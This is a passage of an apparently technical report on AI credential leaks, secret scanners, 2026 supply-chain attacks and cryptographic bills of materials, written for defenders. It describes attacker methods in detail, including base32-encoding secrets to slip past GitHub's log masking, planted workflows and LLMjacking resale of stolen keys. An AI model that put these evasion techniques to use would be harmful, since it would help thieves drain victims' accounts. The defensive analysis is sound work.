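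The score of 0.86 is probably too favourable, because the team improved the prompts using the same 390 packages that produced it. When they chose the best three models on part of the sample and tested them on the rest, F1 averaged 0.82, but the prompts had still been improved using the whole sample. The sample also gives equal weight to groups of different sizes. On average, a model flagged about 8% of packages as containing cryptography, and all five flagged 1,669, so at least 44,000 packages were flagged by none. If 1% of those contained cryptography, the vote would have missed more than 400 packages, and a check of 65 packages from this group could easily find none of them. The method is useful for deciding where to look first, but it should not be used to declare a package free of cryptography.

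A month later, Shaw (2026), in *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing*, gave a language model the code as well. A pattern scanner searched five open-source libraries in Python, JavaScript and Java for 15 kinds of finding, mostly algorithms that a quantum computer would break or weaken, and produced 5,775 matches. Anthropic's Claude then read the code around each match and judged whether it was a real use, a test or something harmless. Shaw labelled 602 matches by hand and found that 298 were genuine uses in production code, 188 were in test code and 116 were harmless for other reasons.

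Shaw reports a precision of 72% after excluding test code, on the grounds that the scanner's list of folders to skip was incomplete. With test code included, precision is 298/602, or about 50%. Every hardcoded key in the sample was in test code. The reported recall is 100% by definition, because Shaw counts a genuine use as missed only if it matched a pattern and was then dropped, and the tool never drops a match. Cryptography that matches none of the 15 patterns is left out of the calculation.

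*Chai* (Villa, Kim et al., 2026) makes more ambitious use of language models for a related task, finding flaws in cryptographic libraries. An AI agent writes an unusual certificate or sign-in token, and the system submits it to every library that handles that format, 47 libraries in all. If one library accepts what the others reject, the agent investigates. The system then looks up which applications depend on that library and checks each one for the same problem. It found two severe flaws in wolfSSL, which its maintainers patched within hours, and more than 100 suspected vulnerabilities in applications.

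*Chai* does not produce an inventory, but it depends on a database of which applications use which libraries, the kind of record that many organisations lack for their own software. Its findings are also easier to check than the results of package sorting. Anyone can repeat a test in which two libraries disagree about the same certificate, but somebody has to read the code to confirm a model's judgement that a package contains no cryptography.

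## How AI credentials leak and how scanners find them

The tools in the previous section look for cryptography in use, such as a call to a library or a server that negotiates TLS. API keys and access tokens need a different kind of search because a leaked key is just a string of characters that can turn up in any text a person or program writes. Marlow depends on six such bearer credentials, and any of them could end up somewhere that no inventory of certificates and algorithms covers.

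### Where credentials escape

Researchers have measured leaks through public code more than through any other channel. Suppose an engineer at Marlow types the hosting-platform token into a script, commits the script to a code repository and deletes the token from the script the next day. Git, the version-control system that most software teams use, keeps the earlier version, so anyone who copies the repository also gets the token. GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34% more than the year before. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper on logins for AI agents, cites the same survey for an 81% rise in leaked keys for AI services.

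*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that these totals depend on what the detectors cover, what the firm counts as a secret and how it removes duplicates, and that a detected key may never have worked. The growth rate is also doubtful. GitGuardian's published total for 2024 was 23.77 million, and 28.65 million is only about 20% more, so the firm has probably recounted 2024 under different rules.

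AI companies leak keys in the same way as everyone else. According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, the security vendor Wiz checked 50 leading AI companies and found verified secrets on GitHub for 65% of them (presumably 65% of those that use GitHub, since some do not). Many were in deleted forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. One leaked secret was a token for Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, that gave access to about a thousand private models.

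Building software creates further copies of a key. A container image stores each build step as a layer, so a key file added in one step and deleted in the next is still in the earlier layer. Notebooks save each cell's output along with its code, so a cell that prints its settings stores the key even if the code only names a variable. On websites, build tools merge code and settings into JavaScript files called bundles, and a misplaced setting can put a server's key into a file that every visitor downloads. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites as a browser loads them and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Of the keys in JavaScript files, 62% appeared only in bundles, so a scan of the source repository would have missed them. The keys had been online for a year on average. About half disappeared within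 two weeks after the team wrote to the owners.

Logs can leak keys even when developers store them as the platform recommends. For *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), Gu, Pu and colleagues collected the code, container images and settings of 972,546 public AI apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, and found thousands that leaked credentials. In 936 apps, the developers had put their keys in the platform's secret settings, as recommended, but the apps still appeared to expose them in run-time logs that any visitor could read. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many of these leaks.

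AI agents have added a newer way for credentials to leak. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, and developers often write the key for each tool into a configuration file. GitGuardian's survey found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (9%) still worked. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to a model, and found that 1,317 (12.4%) could leak private information, most often through detailed logs, error traces and temporary files. Credentials made up 56% of the private information in the servers. The paper's figures count risky paths in the code, few of which may have caused an actual leak.

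People also paste keys into chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a large set of real coding conversations and confirmed by hand that 111 of them contained real API secrets, some of which still worked when the paper came out. Agents publish keys as well. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that matched API-key patterns in the posts of 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though a match may be an example or a fake.

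Much of this text later becomes training data. A language model learns to predict each next piece of that text, including any key in a configuration file, from what comes before it. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) explains that a model is more likely to reproduce a key that appeared many times in its training data, or next to distinctive text such as a provider's name. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, a study by the security vendor Entro, Cabra reports 11,908 secrets in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training. Demir and colleagues say that a vendor's earlier search of this archive probably overstated the danger, because it counted keys that are public by design. Nobody can reliably delete one string from a trained model, so the owner of a leaked key has to revoke it.

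A key can also leak without any mistake by its owner. A company that uses a hosting platform or an AI gateway has to give that service copies of its keys, and an intruder who breaks into the service can take the keys of thousands of customers at once.

### How a secret scanner works

Scanners narrow down the text in up to four steps. The first is pattern matching. Many providers give their keys a fixed shape, and a scanner describes that shape in a regular expression. For example, an AWS access key ID for long-term use is the letters AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits:

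```
AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}
```

The ID is useless without the secret access key, which has no prefix, so scanners look for the key near the ID. TruffleHog, the open-source scanner that Demir and colleagues used, can recognise more than 800 types of secret.

The second step is a test of randomness, which catches keys that have no fixed shape. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)

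Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are the character c, and the sum runs over each distinct character. A string of identical characters scores 0. A random string of 40 hexadecimal digits scores about 3.7 bits per character, and the password `insurance2026` scores about 3.4. A scanner that reports everything above 3.5 would therefore miss the password. It would also report nearly every Git commit identifier, because these are also 40 hexadecimal digits and look as random as a key.

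The third step uses the surrounding text. A random string next to the word `password` in a settings file is more suspicious than the same string in a list of image names, and `insert_your_key` is clearly a placeholder. Some scanners use fixed rules for this step, and others use a trained classifier. *WildCode Revisited* trained a classifier on artificial examples of real keys and placeholders, then applied it to conversations that had already matched a pattern. Of the 209 conversations that passed both steps, 111 held real secrets, a precision of 53%.

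In the fourth step, the scanner tries the key. It sends the provider a harmless request that requires a valid login and reads the status code of the reply. For AWS, TruffleHog calls a function that returns only the number of the account the key belongs to. Demir and colleagues reviewed each check before running it to make sure it changed nothing and revealed no private data. A successful reply is strong evidence that the key is real and dangerous. A failed reply is harder to interpret, because the owner may have recently revoked a real key. Many secrets, such as the password of a database inside a company's network, also can't be tested against a public service. Demir and colleagues found strings that matched 557 types of credential but tested only 14 services.

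### Why most alarms are false

Real secrets are rare compared with the number of strings that a scanner reads. Take a million strings that contain 100 real secrets, and a scanner with 99% recall that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless strings:

True alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alarms = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Precision = 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 37 hours finding 99 secrets. Perfect recall would add only one more secret, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to about 50%. Live checks are so useful because they remove nearly all the false alarms for the services they cover.

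Finding credentials was harder on the websites that Demir and colleagues searched than in this example. TruffleHog's patterns for the 14 services produced about 2 million candidates, of which 0.09% were working credentials.

| Service | Candidates | Working keys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% |
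| GitHub | about 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |

The differences mostly come from the shape of the keys. A Telegram token is a number, a colon and a longer string, and little else on the web looks like that. The GitHub pattern accepted any 40 hexadecimal digits, so it also matched session numbers, file fingerprints and tracking codes. The share for OpenAI is low because most of the rejected strings were well-formed keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced. These keys were no longer dangerous but were evidence of earlier leaks, so 17% understates the pattern's precision.

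### What scanners miss

Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing every secret in the test data. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) collected 194 real credentials from the JavaScript bundles of 113 company applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus, a general language model, found the most, 166 (86%), followed by SecretSifter, a scanner that examines live web traffic, with 151 (78%).

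Both figures are probably too high for other settings. A language model and a human analyst compiled the list, so it has the same weakness as Näther and Hirsch's handmade list. *SecretSifter* (2026), the tool's own paper, uses a similar set of 198 credentials and acknowledges that its author built the detector knowing which types of credential the organisation used. The set contains real credentials, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) identifies only one public benchmark, CredData. Its makers ran open-source scanners and reviewed the results, so it could easily be missing secrets that no scanner reported.

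The text around a key can determine whether a scanner finds it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes a test that changed only the character after the key. Of 16 characters that commonly appear there in real code, 8 caused Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, to miss the key. TruffleHog found 67% of the credentials when each stood alone in a file, all of them when a file held several, and 83% in a realistic settings file. It found no AWS key when the matching secret access key was not nearby. The paper does not rank the tools, because a test file that suits one design can make another look bad.

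Three thefts in 2026 show how much these methods can do against a real attacker.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source AI gateway, and criminals have published malicious versions of it twice. The first attack began on 19 March 2026, when a criminal group known as TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of Trivy, the image scanner mentioned in the previous section. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), LiteLLM's automated build system installed the new version without anyone checking it, and the tampered scanner could read the credentials in that system. These included the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM says one cause was that its build and release steps all shared one environment.

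On 24 March, the group published two malicious releases, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data with 433,909 files and linked part of it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, but stressed that exposure does not prove a break-in. Many of the files contain passwords and keys but nothing that identifies their owner, so some victims may never find out.

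Scanning code for secrets would not have helped these victims, because the archive consists largely of data from build machines, where programs need keys in readable form to run. Trivy's role suggests that scanners are also a risk, since a scanner has to read everything it checks, which makes it a good place for an attacker to hide.

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but on 21 October the process built, signed and published another malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that this version was available from PyPI for 104 minutes and as a Docker image for about two and a half hours. The attacker used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the release process, one to approve the change and one to delete the records. The stolen tokens apparently came from the logs of LiteLLM's own internal gateway, which was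 reachable from the internet. LiteLLM had seen the coding agent Claude Code include users' GitHub tokens in responses, and a gateway that logs responses also stores any tokens in them.

This explanation comes from the company's first updates, and LiteLLM (2026) later warned that parts of them were inaccurate or incomplete. It is still plausible, because in March, six days before the first malicious release, the company had dealt with a bug in the gateway that could write customers' API keys into logs and monitoring data in plain text.

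GitHub tokens now have a distinctive prefix, so a simple pattern would have found them in the logs, but most teams point their scanners at code. An AI gateway's logs contain whatever users and agents send through it, so the logs need the same checks.

### OpenCode and the autumn thefts

OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent. Its Console service stores a team's OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and uses them on members' behalf, so that the team can share access to AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 16 October an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was retiring, and that the keys stored by 1.4% of Console users may have leaked. According to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), users reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode attributed the theft to attempted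 distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It has not said how the intruder got in.

A scanner on the customer's side would have found nothing, since customers had put their keys where OpenCode asked for them. A live check would have shown that the keys worked, as their owners expected. Customers needed a record of which outside services held each key, and OpenCode needed to delete the stored keys from the old system before shutting it down.

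OpenCode was one of many. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed security incidents between October and early November, Infobae reports. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* later put the total at 15. The attackers mainly wanted environment variables, the settings where these platforms keep customers' passwords and keys. Intruders also broke into the hosting companies Railway and Zeabur, and Zeabur is closing as a result. Wiz found no flaw common to all the incidents and too little evidence to blame one group.

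A stolen key can expose other credentials, as happened after a theft at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a read-only store of recorded agent sessions. The attacker used the key to copy the recordings, some of which contained users' credentials, and used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal services. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 users received it over about 11 hours. The recordings were mostly from 2025, and scanning them for credentials before sharing them might well have stopped the attacker from getting further.

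### GhostAction

GhostAction is a series of attacks on GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, called workflows, whenever code changes. These workflows often hold keys to cloud accounts and package indexes. GitGuardian described the first wave in September 2025, when attackers used 327 people's accounts to add workflows to 817 repositories and stole 3,325 secrets.

The attacks returned in August 2026. According to GitGuardian figures reported by ENTER.CO, GitHub's approval checks stopped most of the malicious workflows, but 26 secrets still leaked. The largest wave came on 8 and 9 October, when the attackers used about 1,900 hijacked accounts to plant workflows in more than 30,000 repositories and tried to extract 3,174 secrets. Nobody knows how many they obtained. GitHub began blocking the workflow on 9 October, and the waves on 10 and 12 October failed.

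The October version also contained a secret scanner. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that the scanner used regular expressions to search each repository's files and full Git history for secrets, including keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and the model gateway OpenRouter. A key that an engineer deleted from the code months ago is still in that history, but a thief can use it only if nobody has revoked it. Owners who had already scanned their own history and revoked the keys they found would have lost nothing to this part of the attack.

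But scanning would not have protected the other keys. GitHub stores workflow secrets separately from the code and passes them to a job when it runs, so a code scan does not find them. The planted workflow referenced the secrets by name, as legitimate jobs do, and its file name, `security-audit.yml`, made it look harmless. To detect the attack, a team would have to watch for new or changed workflow files and for accounts that suddenly edit many repositories.

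GitHub also tries to hide secrets in workflow logs, but another campaign got around this with a trick that works against many pattern matchers. In Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), Wiz explains that GitHub hides a secret only if it appears exactly as stored. The planted workflow first converted each secret to base32, a different way of writing the same data, so GitHub printed the encoded secret in full. The attacker downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. Because the data left through GitHub's own interface, companies had no suspicious connection to block.

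By 5 October, owners had cleaned only 124 of 772 repositories from the earlier 2026 waves. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a new campaign that began on 10 November and ran its malware in more than 1,800 repositories. In over 100 cases, the attacker inserted the malware into workflow files left behind by GhostAction. Aikido, the security company that discovered the campaign, thinks different people were responsible.

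### What thieves do with a stolen key

LLMjacking, a term the security vendor Sysdig coined in 2024, is now an organised trade. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* summarises it. Some groups break into companies, and others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers conclude that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) describes another service that sold access at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

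Wiz tracked two companies' keys after a break-in at one of the autumn platforms. Infobae reports that in both cases the first unauthorised use was a single request about 30 minutes after the theft, from a home internet address that was testing several organisations' keys at once. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked, until heavy use began on the fourth day. The second key, which had usage restrictions, turned up after a week in what looked like a resale pool.

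Other cases are faster. Cabra's colleagues at Entro deliberately posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The keys' permissions prevented any real use of AI models. CrowdStrike, another security company, investigated a theft in May 2026, which Shivam recounts in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

| Case | First test | Heavy use | Reported cost |
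|---|---|---|---|
| Keys posted in public as bait (Cabra) | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest | Blocked | None |
| First company's key (Infobae, from Wiz) | About 30 minutes | Day 4: about 800,000 calls in 30 hours | Over $100,000 for the two keys together, at list prices |
| Second company's key (Infobae, from Wiz) | About 30 minutes | Day 7: about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours | (included above) |
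| LiteLLM's October release (Help Net Security, from Wiz) | About 4.5 hours | Not reported | Not reported |
| Supplier of Jet Night (Help Net Security, from Google) | Not reported | Over 500,000 calls in under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million |
| Cloud account, May 2026 (Shivam, from CrowdStrike) | Not reported | Nearly 200,000 requests in 2 minutes | Not reported |

The number of calls doesn't reliably predict the bill. Jet Night's supplier cost the victim nearly $2 a call, while calls on the two keys Wiz followed cost roughly 4 cents each. The difference probably comes from which models the thieves used and how much text they sent. An alert that counts requests could therefore miss the more expensive theft.

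For a company such as Marlow, the loss depends on how fast the thief spends and on how long the company takes to respond:

Loss ≈ spending rate × (time to notice + time to revoke)

Losses in the Jet Night case ran at roughly $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a company that takes an hour to notice and revoke the stolen credential loses that much, and one that relies on a daily cost report could lose the whole million. A spending cap of $5,000 would stop the thief in about two and a half minutes, provided the provider enforces the cap immediately and the thief cannot raise it. Mandiant found several cases in which the victim had switched AI services off and the attacker used stolen access keys to switch them on. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one attacker also kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around usage limits.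 Companies therefore need alerts for newly enabled services and new accounts, as well as for spending.

The days between the first test and heavy use are the best time to act. Marlow's gateway calls the model providers from a few known servers, so even one successful request from a home internet address is good reason to revoke the key. A volume-based alert would miss that request and the 14 to 120 calls a day that followed. Google's researchers also saw thieves test keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alarms. AWS customers cannot rely on watching for the account-number call that scanners use, because the thieves in Entro's experiment never made it. One requested the account's spending history instead.

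Keys that leak in public leave much less time to respond. A nightly scan finds a new leak after 12 hours on average, while someone first tried to use Entro's bait keys after 17 minutes. The scan therefore has to run before the code leaves the developer's machine, or the provider has to disable the key automatically. Demir and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure already respond to some public leaks by disabling the key or warning the owner.

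Some thieves wait much longer. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026), a review of attacks in the first half of the year, describes access tokens that attackers stole in May and that other groups apparently used weeks later. An attacker may still have a key that shows no suspicious activity in the days after a leak, so the owner has to revoke it anyway.

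## What an inventory records and how it stays accurate

When a key leaks, its owner has to know which programs use it, which outside companies hold a copy, and how to replace it without breaking anything. Scanners report almost none of this. A scan result records what one tool found in one place on one day, such as a call to an ECDSA signing function in Marlow's release script. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) gathers such findings for one product or system, usually for a single release. A cryptographic inventory covers the whole organisation, including assets that belong to no release, such as certificates on servers, master keys in the KMS and API keys issued by other companies. People and programs keep it up to date.

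*Cryptographic Inventory* (Molchanovsky, Montblanch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the bank HSBC and several outside partners, gives the example of an application that supports both SHA-1 and SHA-256. Its CBOM lists both but doesn't show which one the company has switched on. This limitation applies mainly to CBOMs generated from source code. A tool that reads a server's settings, such as CBOMkit-theia, can come closer to identifying the active one.

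### The CycloneDX format

IBM proposed the CBOM in December 2022 as an extension of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the security foundation OWASP published a CBOM guide in April 2024, and that version 1.6 of CycloneDX, the format used for CBOMs, became the international standard ECMA-424 that June. The examples below use CycloneDX 1.7.

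A CycloneDX file describes one application and lists its components. Each cryptographic component has one of four asset types.

| Asset type | What the record holds | Example at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| `algorithm` | Kind of algorithm, key length or other parameters, mode, functions, strength against ordinary and quantum computers | AES-256 for model files |
| `certificate` | Subject, issuer, validity dates, links to the signing algorithm and the public key | The live service's TLS certificate |
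| `protocol` | Type (such as TLS or IPsec), version, cipher suites | TLS 1.3 on the live service |
| `related-crypto-material` | Kind, identifier, state, size, dates, form of protection, link to an algorithm | The model signing key |

The last type is a catch-all that also covers passwords, credentials and tokens, as Liu (2026) notes in *Cryptographic Asset Discovery and Inventory*. Marlow's six bearer credentials therefore fit, although an API key has no algorithm to link to. The `state` field follows the key life cycle in NIST's SP 800-57, with values such as active, suspended and destroyed.

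Every component has a reference name that other components use to point to it. A certificate points to its public key, which points to its algorithm, so a program can start from "RSA-2048" and follow the links back to every certificate that relies on it. A separate list records two kinds of dependency. In Liu's example, the web server nginx `dependsOn` the library `libssl.so`, which `provides` TLS 1.2. The distinction helps set priorities, because a library that merely provides an obsolete protocol is less urgent to fix than a program that uses it.

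The CycloneDX format does not check whether a record makes sense. In a sample certificate that CycloneDX publishes, the certificate expired in November 2017, but the file is dated January 2024 and lists the certificate's key as "active". The sample is only an illustration, but a real record with the same dates would also be valid in the format.

### A sample record

The record below describes the key that signs Marlow's released models.

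```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:7d0c2f5e-3b1a-4c8e-9f27-51c6a0d4e8b3",
  "version": 14,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T02:10:00Z",
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "app/model-release",
      "name": "model-release",
      "version": "8.2"
    },
    "distributionConstraints": { "tlp": "AMBER" }
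  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "cryptographic-asset",
      "bom-ref": "key/model-signing-2026",
      "name": "Model signing key 2026",
      "cryptoProperties": {
        "assetType": "related-crypto-material",
        "relatedCryptoMaterialProperties": {
          "type": "private-key",
          "id": "kms-key-5f21",
          "state": "active",
          "size": 256,
          "algorithmRef": "alg/ecdsa-p256-sha256",
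          "securedBy": { "mechanism": "HSM" },
          "creationDate": "2026-02-02T09:00:00Z",
          "activationDate": "2026-02-09T09:00:00Z",
          "expirationDate": "2027-02-09T09:00:00Z"
        }
      },
      "properties": [
        { "name": "marlow:owner", "value": "Model release team" },
        { "name": "marlow:purpose", "value": "Sign released models only" },
        { "name": "marlow:protects", "value": "Models on production servers" },
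        { "name": "marlow:callers", "value": "Release job signs; servers verify" },
        { "name": "marlow:copies-outside", "value": "None" },
        { "name": "marlow:last-seen", "value": "2026-12-01, KMS query" },
        { "name": "marlow:replace", "value": "1 create key; 2 send public key to all servers; 3 sign new releases with it; 4 re-sign models in use; 5 remove old public key" }
      ]
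    },
    {
      "type": "cryptographic-asset",
      "bom-ref": "alg/ecdsa-p256-sha256",
      "name": "ECDSA P-256 with SHA-256",
      "cryptoProperties": {
        "assetType": "algorithm",
        "algorithmProperties": {
          "primitive": "signature",
          "parameterSetIdentifier": "P-256",
          "executionEnvironment": "hardware",
          "cryptoFunctions": [ "sign", "verify" ],
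          "classicalSecurityLevel": 128,
          "nistQuantumSecurityLevel": 0
        },
        "oid": "1.2.840.10045.4.3.2"
      }
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "app/model-release", "dependsOn": [ "key/model-signing-2026" ] },
    { "ref": "key/model-signing-2026", "dependsOn": [ "alg/ecdsa-p256-sha256" ] }
  ]
}
```

CycloneDX defines every field except the seven whose names begin with `marlow:`. It permits such entries under `properties` but doesn't define them, so Marlow has to decide what to call them and who fills them in. A KMS query can supply the size, state and dates, and the KMS's access log can help identify the callers. A person has to write the rest, above all the steps to replace the key. The order of those steps matters because a server that receives a model signed with the new key before it has the new public key will not load the model.

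The record contains the key's KMS identifier but never the key itself. The quantum security level of 0 means a quantum computer could forge the key's signatures, so the key belongs on the replacement list.

### What the format leaves out

Marlow's additions resemble those that Jayati Dev of Comcast, a large US cable operator, has proposed. Dev's *Output Schema Based on Cryptographic Bill of Materials (CBoM) for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, an Internet-Draft of April 2026 (draft-dev-xipher-cbom-extension-00), sets out where the CBOM falls short as an inventory. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts the draft, but anyone may submit one, and this one has no standing as a standard.

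Dev's main complaint is that a CBOM has fields for everything a tool could collect, many of them left blank, but lacks the information a team needs to act. It has no score for how critical an asset is. It can list an algorithm without showing where it came from, and it can record the same cipher suites twice, once under a protocol and once under an algorithm. Dev cuts the format's 55 fields to 28 and groups them by application, so that each asset inherits its application's owner and importance.

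Dev's comparison shows no counterpart in the CBOM for 13 of the 28 fields, including an asset's purpose, the team responsible for it, its discovery date, whether it complies with policy and whether it can be upgraded. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap. For example, it shows no counterpart for a protocol's name, although the protocol record in CycloneDX's *Cryptographic Protocol* has a `type` field for it. But it understates the gap when it matches an application's owner to the CBOM field for a component's authors, because the people who wrote a library can rarely approve replacing a key.

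The shorter list suits Dev's purpose, preparing for quantum computers, better than it suits general hygiene. Its asset types are libraries, protocols and certificates, and it records keys as a detail of the library that uses them. It omits a key's state, creation date and storage method, so Marlow could not use it to find old or badly stored keys. Marlow would also do better to calculate compliance from the current policy than to store it as a field, because a stored "yes" can become wrong when the policy changes.

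### Merging, owners and updates

Several tools usually find the same asset. A port scan of Marlow's live service returns its TLS certificate, the certificate manager lists it, a public Certificate Transparency log contains it, and an image scanner finds the file in a container. The inventory should record one certificate with four observations, each with its source and date.

The simplest way to match certificate records is to compute each certificate's SHA-256 hash, or fingerprint, and merge the records whose hashes agree. A renewed certificate has a new hash even if its key is unchanged, so the inventory also needs the hash of the public key. If two certificates share a public key, the key is at least as old as the earlier certificate. The inventory can therefore identify the renewals that Barker and Barker warn about, which reuse an old key.

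The inventory should identify API keys and passwords by a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that the inventory service holds. A thief who steals the inventory could test guesses against a plain hash of a weak password, but can't do so against a keyed hash without the secret. Two tools can still use the keyed hash to recognise the same credential. Findings in source code have no fingerprint, so the software has to match them by repository, file, function and algorithm. Line numbers are unreliable because they shift as the code is edited.

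pkg.go.dev's *qryx* (2026) describes a small open-source program that works roughly along these lines. It combines findings from code, container images, live TLS services, certificates and cloud KMS records in one graph, then exports a CBOM. A large organisation may also have several inventories that disagree. Molchanovsky and colleagues recommend choosing a "golden source", a trusted repository on which other systems base their decisions. They accept that a global company may need separate national inventories beneath it where local law requires data to stay in the country.

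Software can also suggest owners by checking who controls the repository, pays for the cloud account or ordered the certificate. Someone still has to confirm the suggestion, because the person who ordered a certificate three years ago may have left. Assets without a confirmed owner should go on a visible list with a deadline, since missing owners were the biggest obstacle in *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability*.

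Each record also needs the date a tool last detected the asset. If a port scan no longer finds a certificate, the server may be gone or a firewall may have blocked the scan, so it is safer to mark the record "not seen" and ask the owner than to delete it at once.

Code changes too often for periodic scans to keep up, so the build pipeline has to update the inventory:

1. The pipeline scans each new release and produces a CBOM.
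2. The inventory compares it with the CBOM of the previous release.
3. A new key, certificate or algorithm without an owner and a purpose stops the release, or at least raises a warning.
4. When the release goes live, the deployment system reports which servers run it, and the inventory links the assets to those servers.

Suppose an engineer updates a library whose new version signs with a different algorithm by default. The comparison in step 2 would show the change even though nobody at Marlow edited any cryptographic code, provided that the scanner covers the library. But the inventory is only as trustworthy as the pipeline that produces it. LiteLLM's attackers changed its release process in October, and with that access they could also have falsified a CBOM. Regular scans from outside the pipeline are a check against such tampering.

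### Accounts from large operators

Comcast has built tools of this kind. Dev's 2026 USENIX Security talk, *Cryptography at Scale*, presented XIPHER, a method and set of tools for finding certificates, keys, algorithms and protocols in source code, network traffic, infrastructure and other companies' systems. According to the talk's abstract, different teams often manage these assets, which is consistent with the draft's emphasis on owners. The abstract gives no figures for coverage, accuracy or cost. IETF's *FLAIR Cryptography Discovery* (2026), a companion draft from Comcast, aims to cover many programming languages without a separate tool for each.

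Meta starts its inventory with running code. Most of its programs use one managed cryptographic library, FBCrypto, which handles so many operations that Meta had to design its logging specially. Meta (2024) uses the logs to find weakened algorithms that programs still call and to decide which uses to move first to post-quantum algorithms. Few companies have a single library to monitor, and even Meta's logs do not cover everything. Encryption Consulting explains that Meta supplements automated monitoring with developers' reports of new designs and of old uses that the monitoring misses. In a later account of its migration, Meta (2026) treats the inventory as an early step, before deployment.

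Campus Technology's *Organizations Advised to Expand Threat Modeling in Preparation for Quantum-Era Attacks* (2026) quotes similar advice from two Microsoft researchers, Michael Howard and Simone Curzi. They warn that scanners may overlook cryptography supplied by operating systems, cloud platforms, outside frameworks and hardware. They recommend threat modelling, in which a team examines a system's design for what could go wrong. Molchanovsky and colleagues also write that current tools can find only some of an organisation's assets, but they don't say what share.

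### Estimating what is missing

An organisation can estimate that portion by comparing two independent scans. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

Suppose a company looks for certificates in two ways. A port scan finds 300, a search of the files on its servers finds 200, and 150 appear in both. The port scan therefore found 150 of the file search's 200 certificates, or 75%. If it found 75% of all certificates as well, the total is 300/0.75 = 400. In general,

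N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 300 × 200 / 150 = 400

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each scan found and m is the number in both. The two scans together found 300 + 200 − 150 = 350 different certificates, so the inventory is about 350/400 = 87.5% complete and about 50 certificates are missing. Chance alone makes the total uncertain:

standard error ≈ √(n₁ n₂ (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m³) ≈ 11.5

The 95% range is therefore roughly 377 to 423 certificates, which means that between 27 and 73 are missing.

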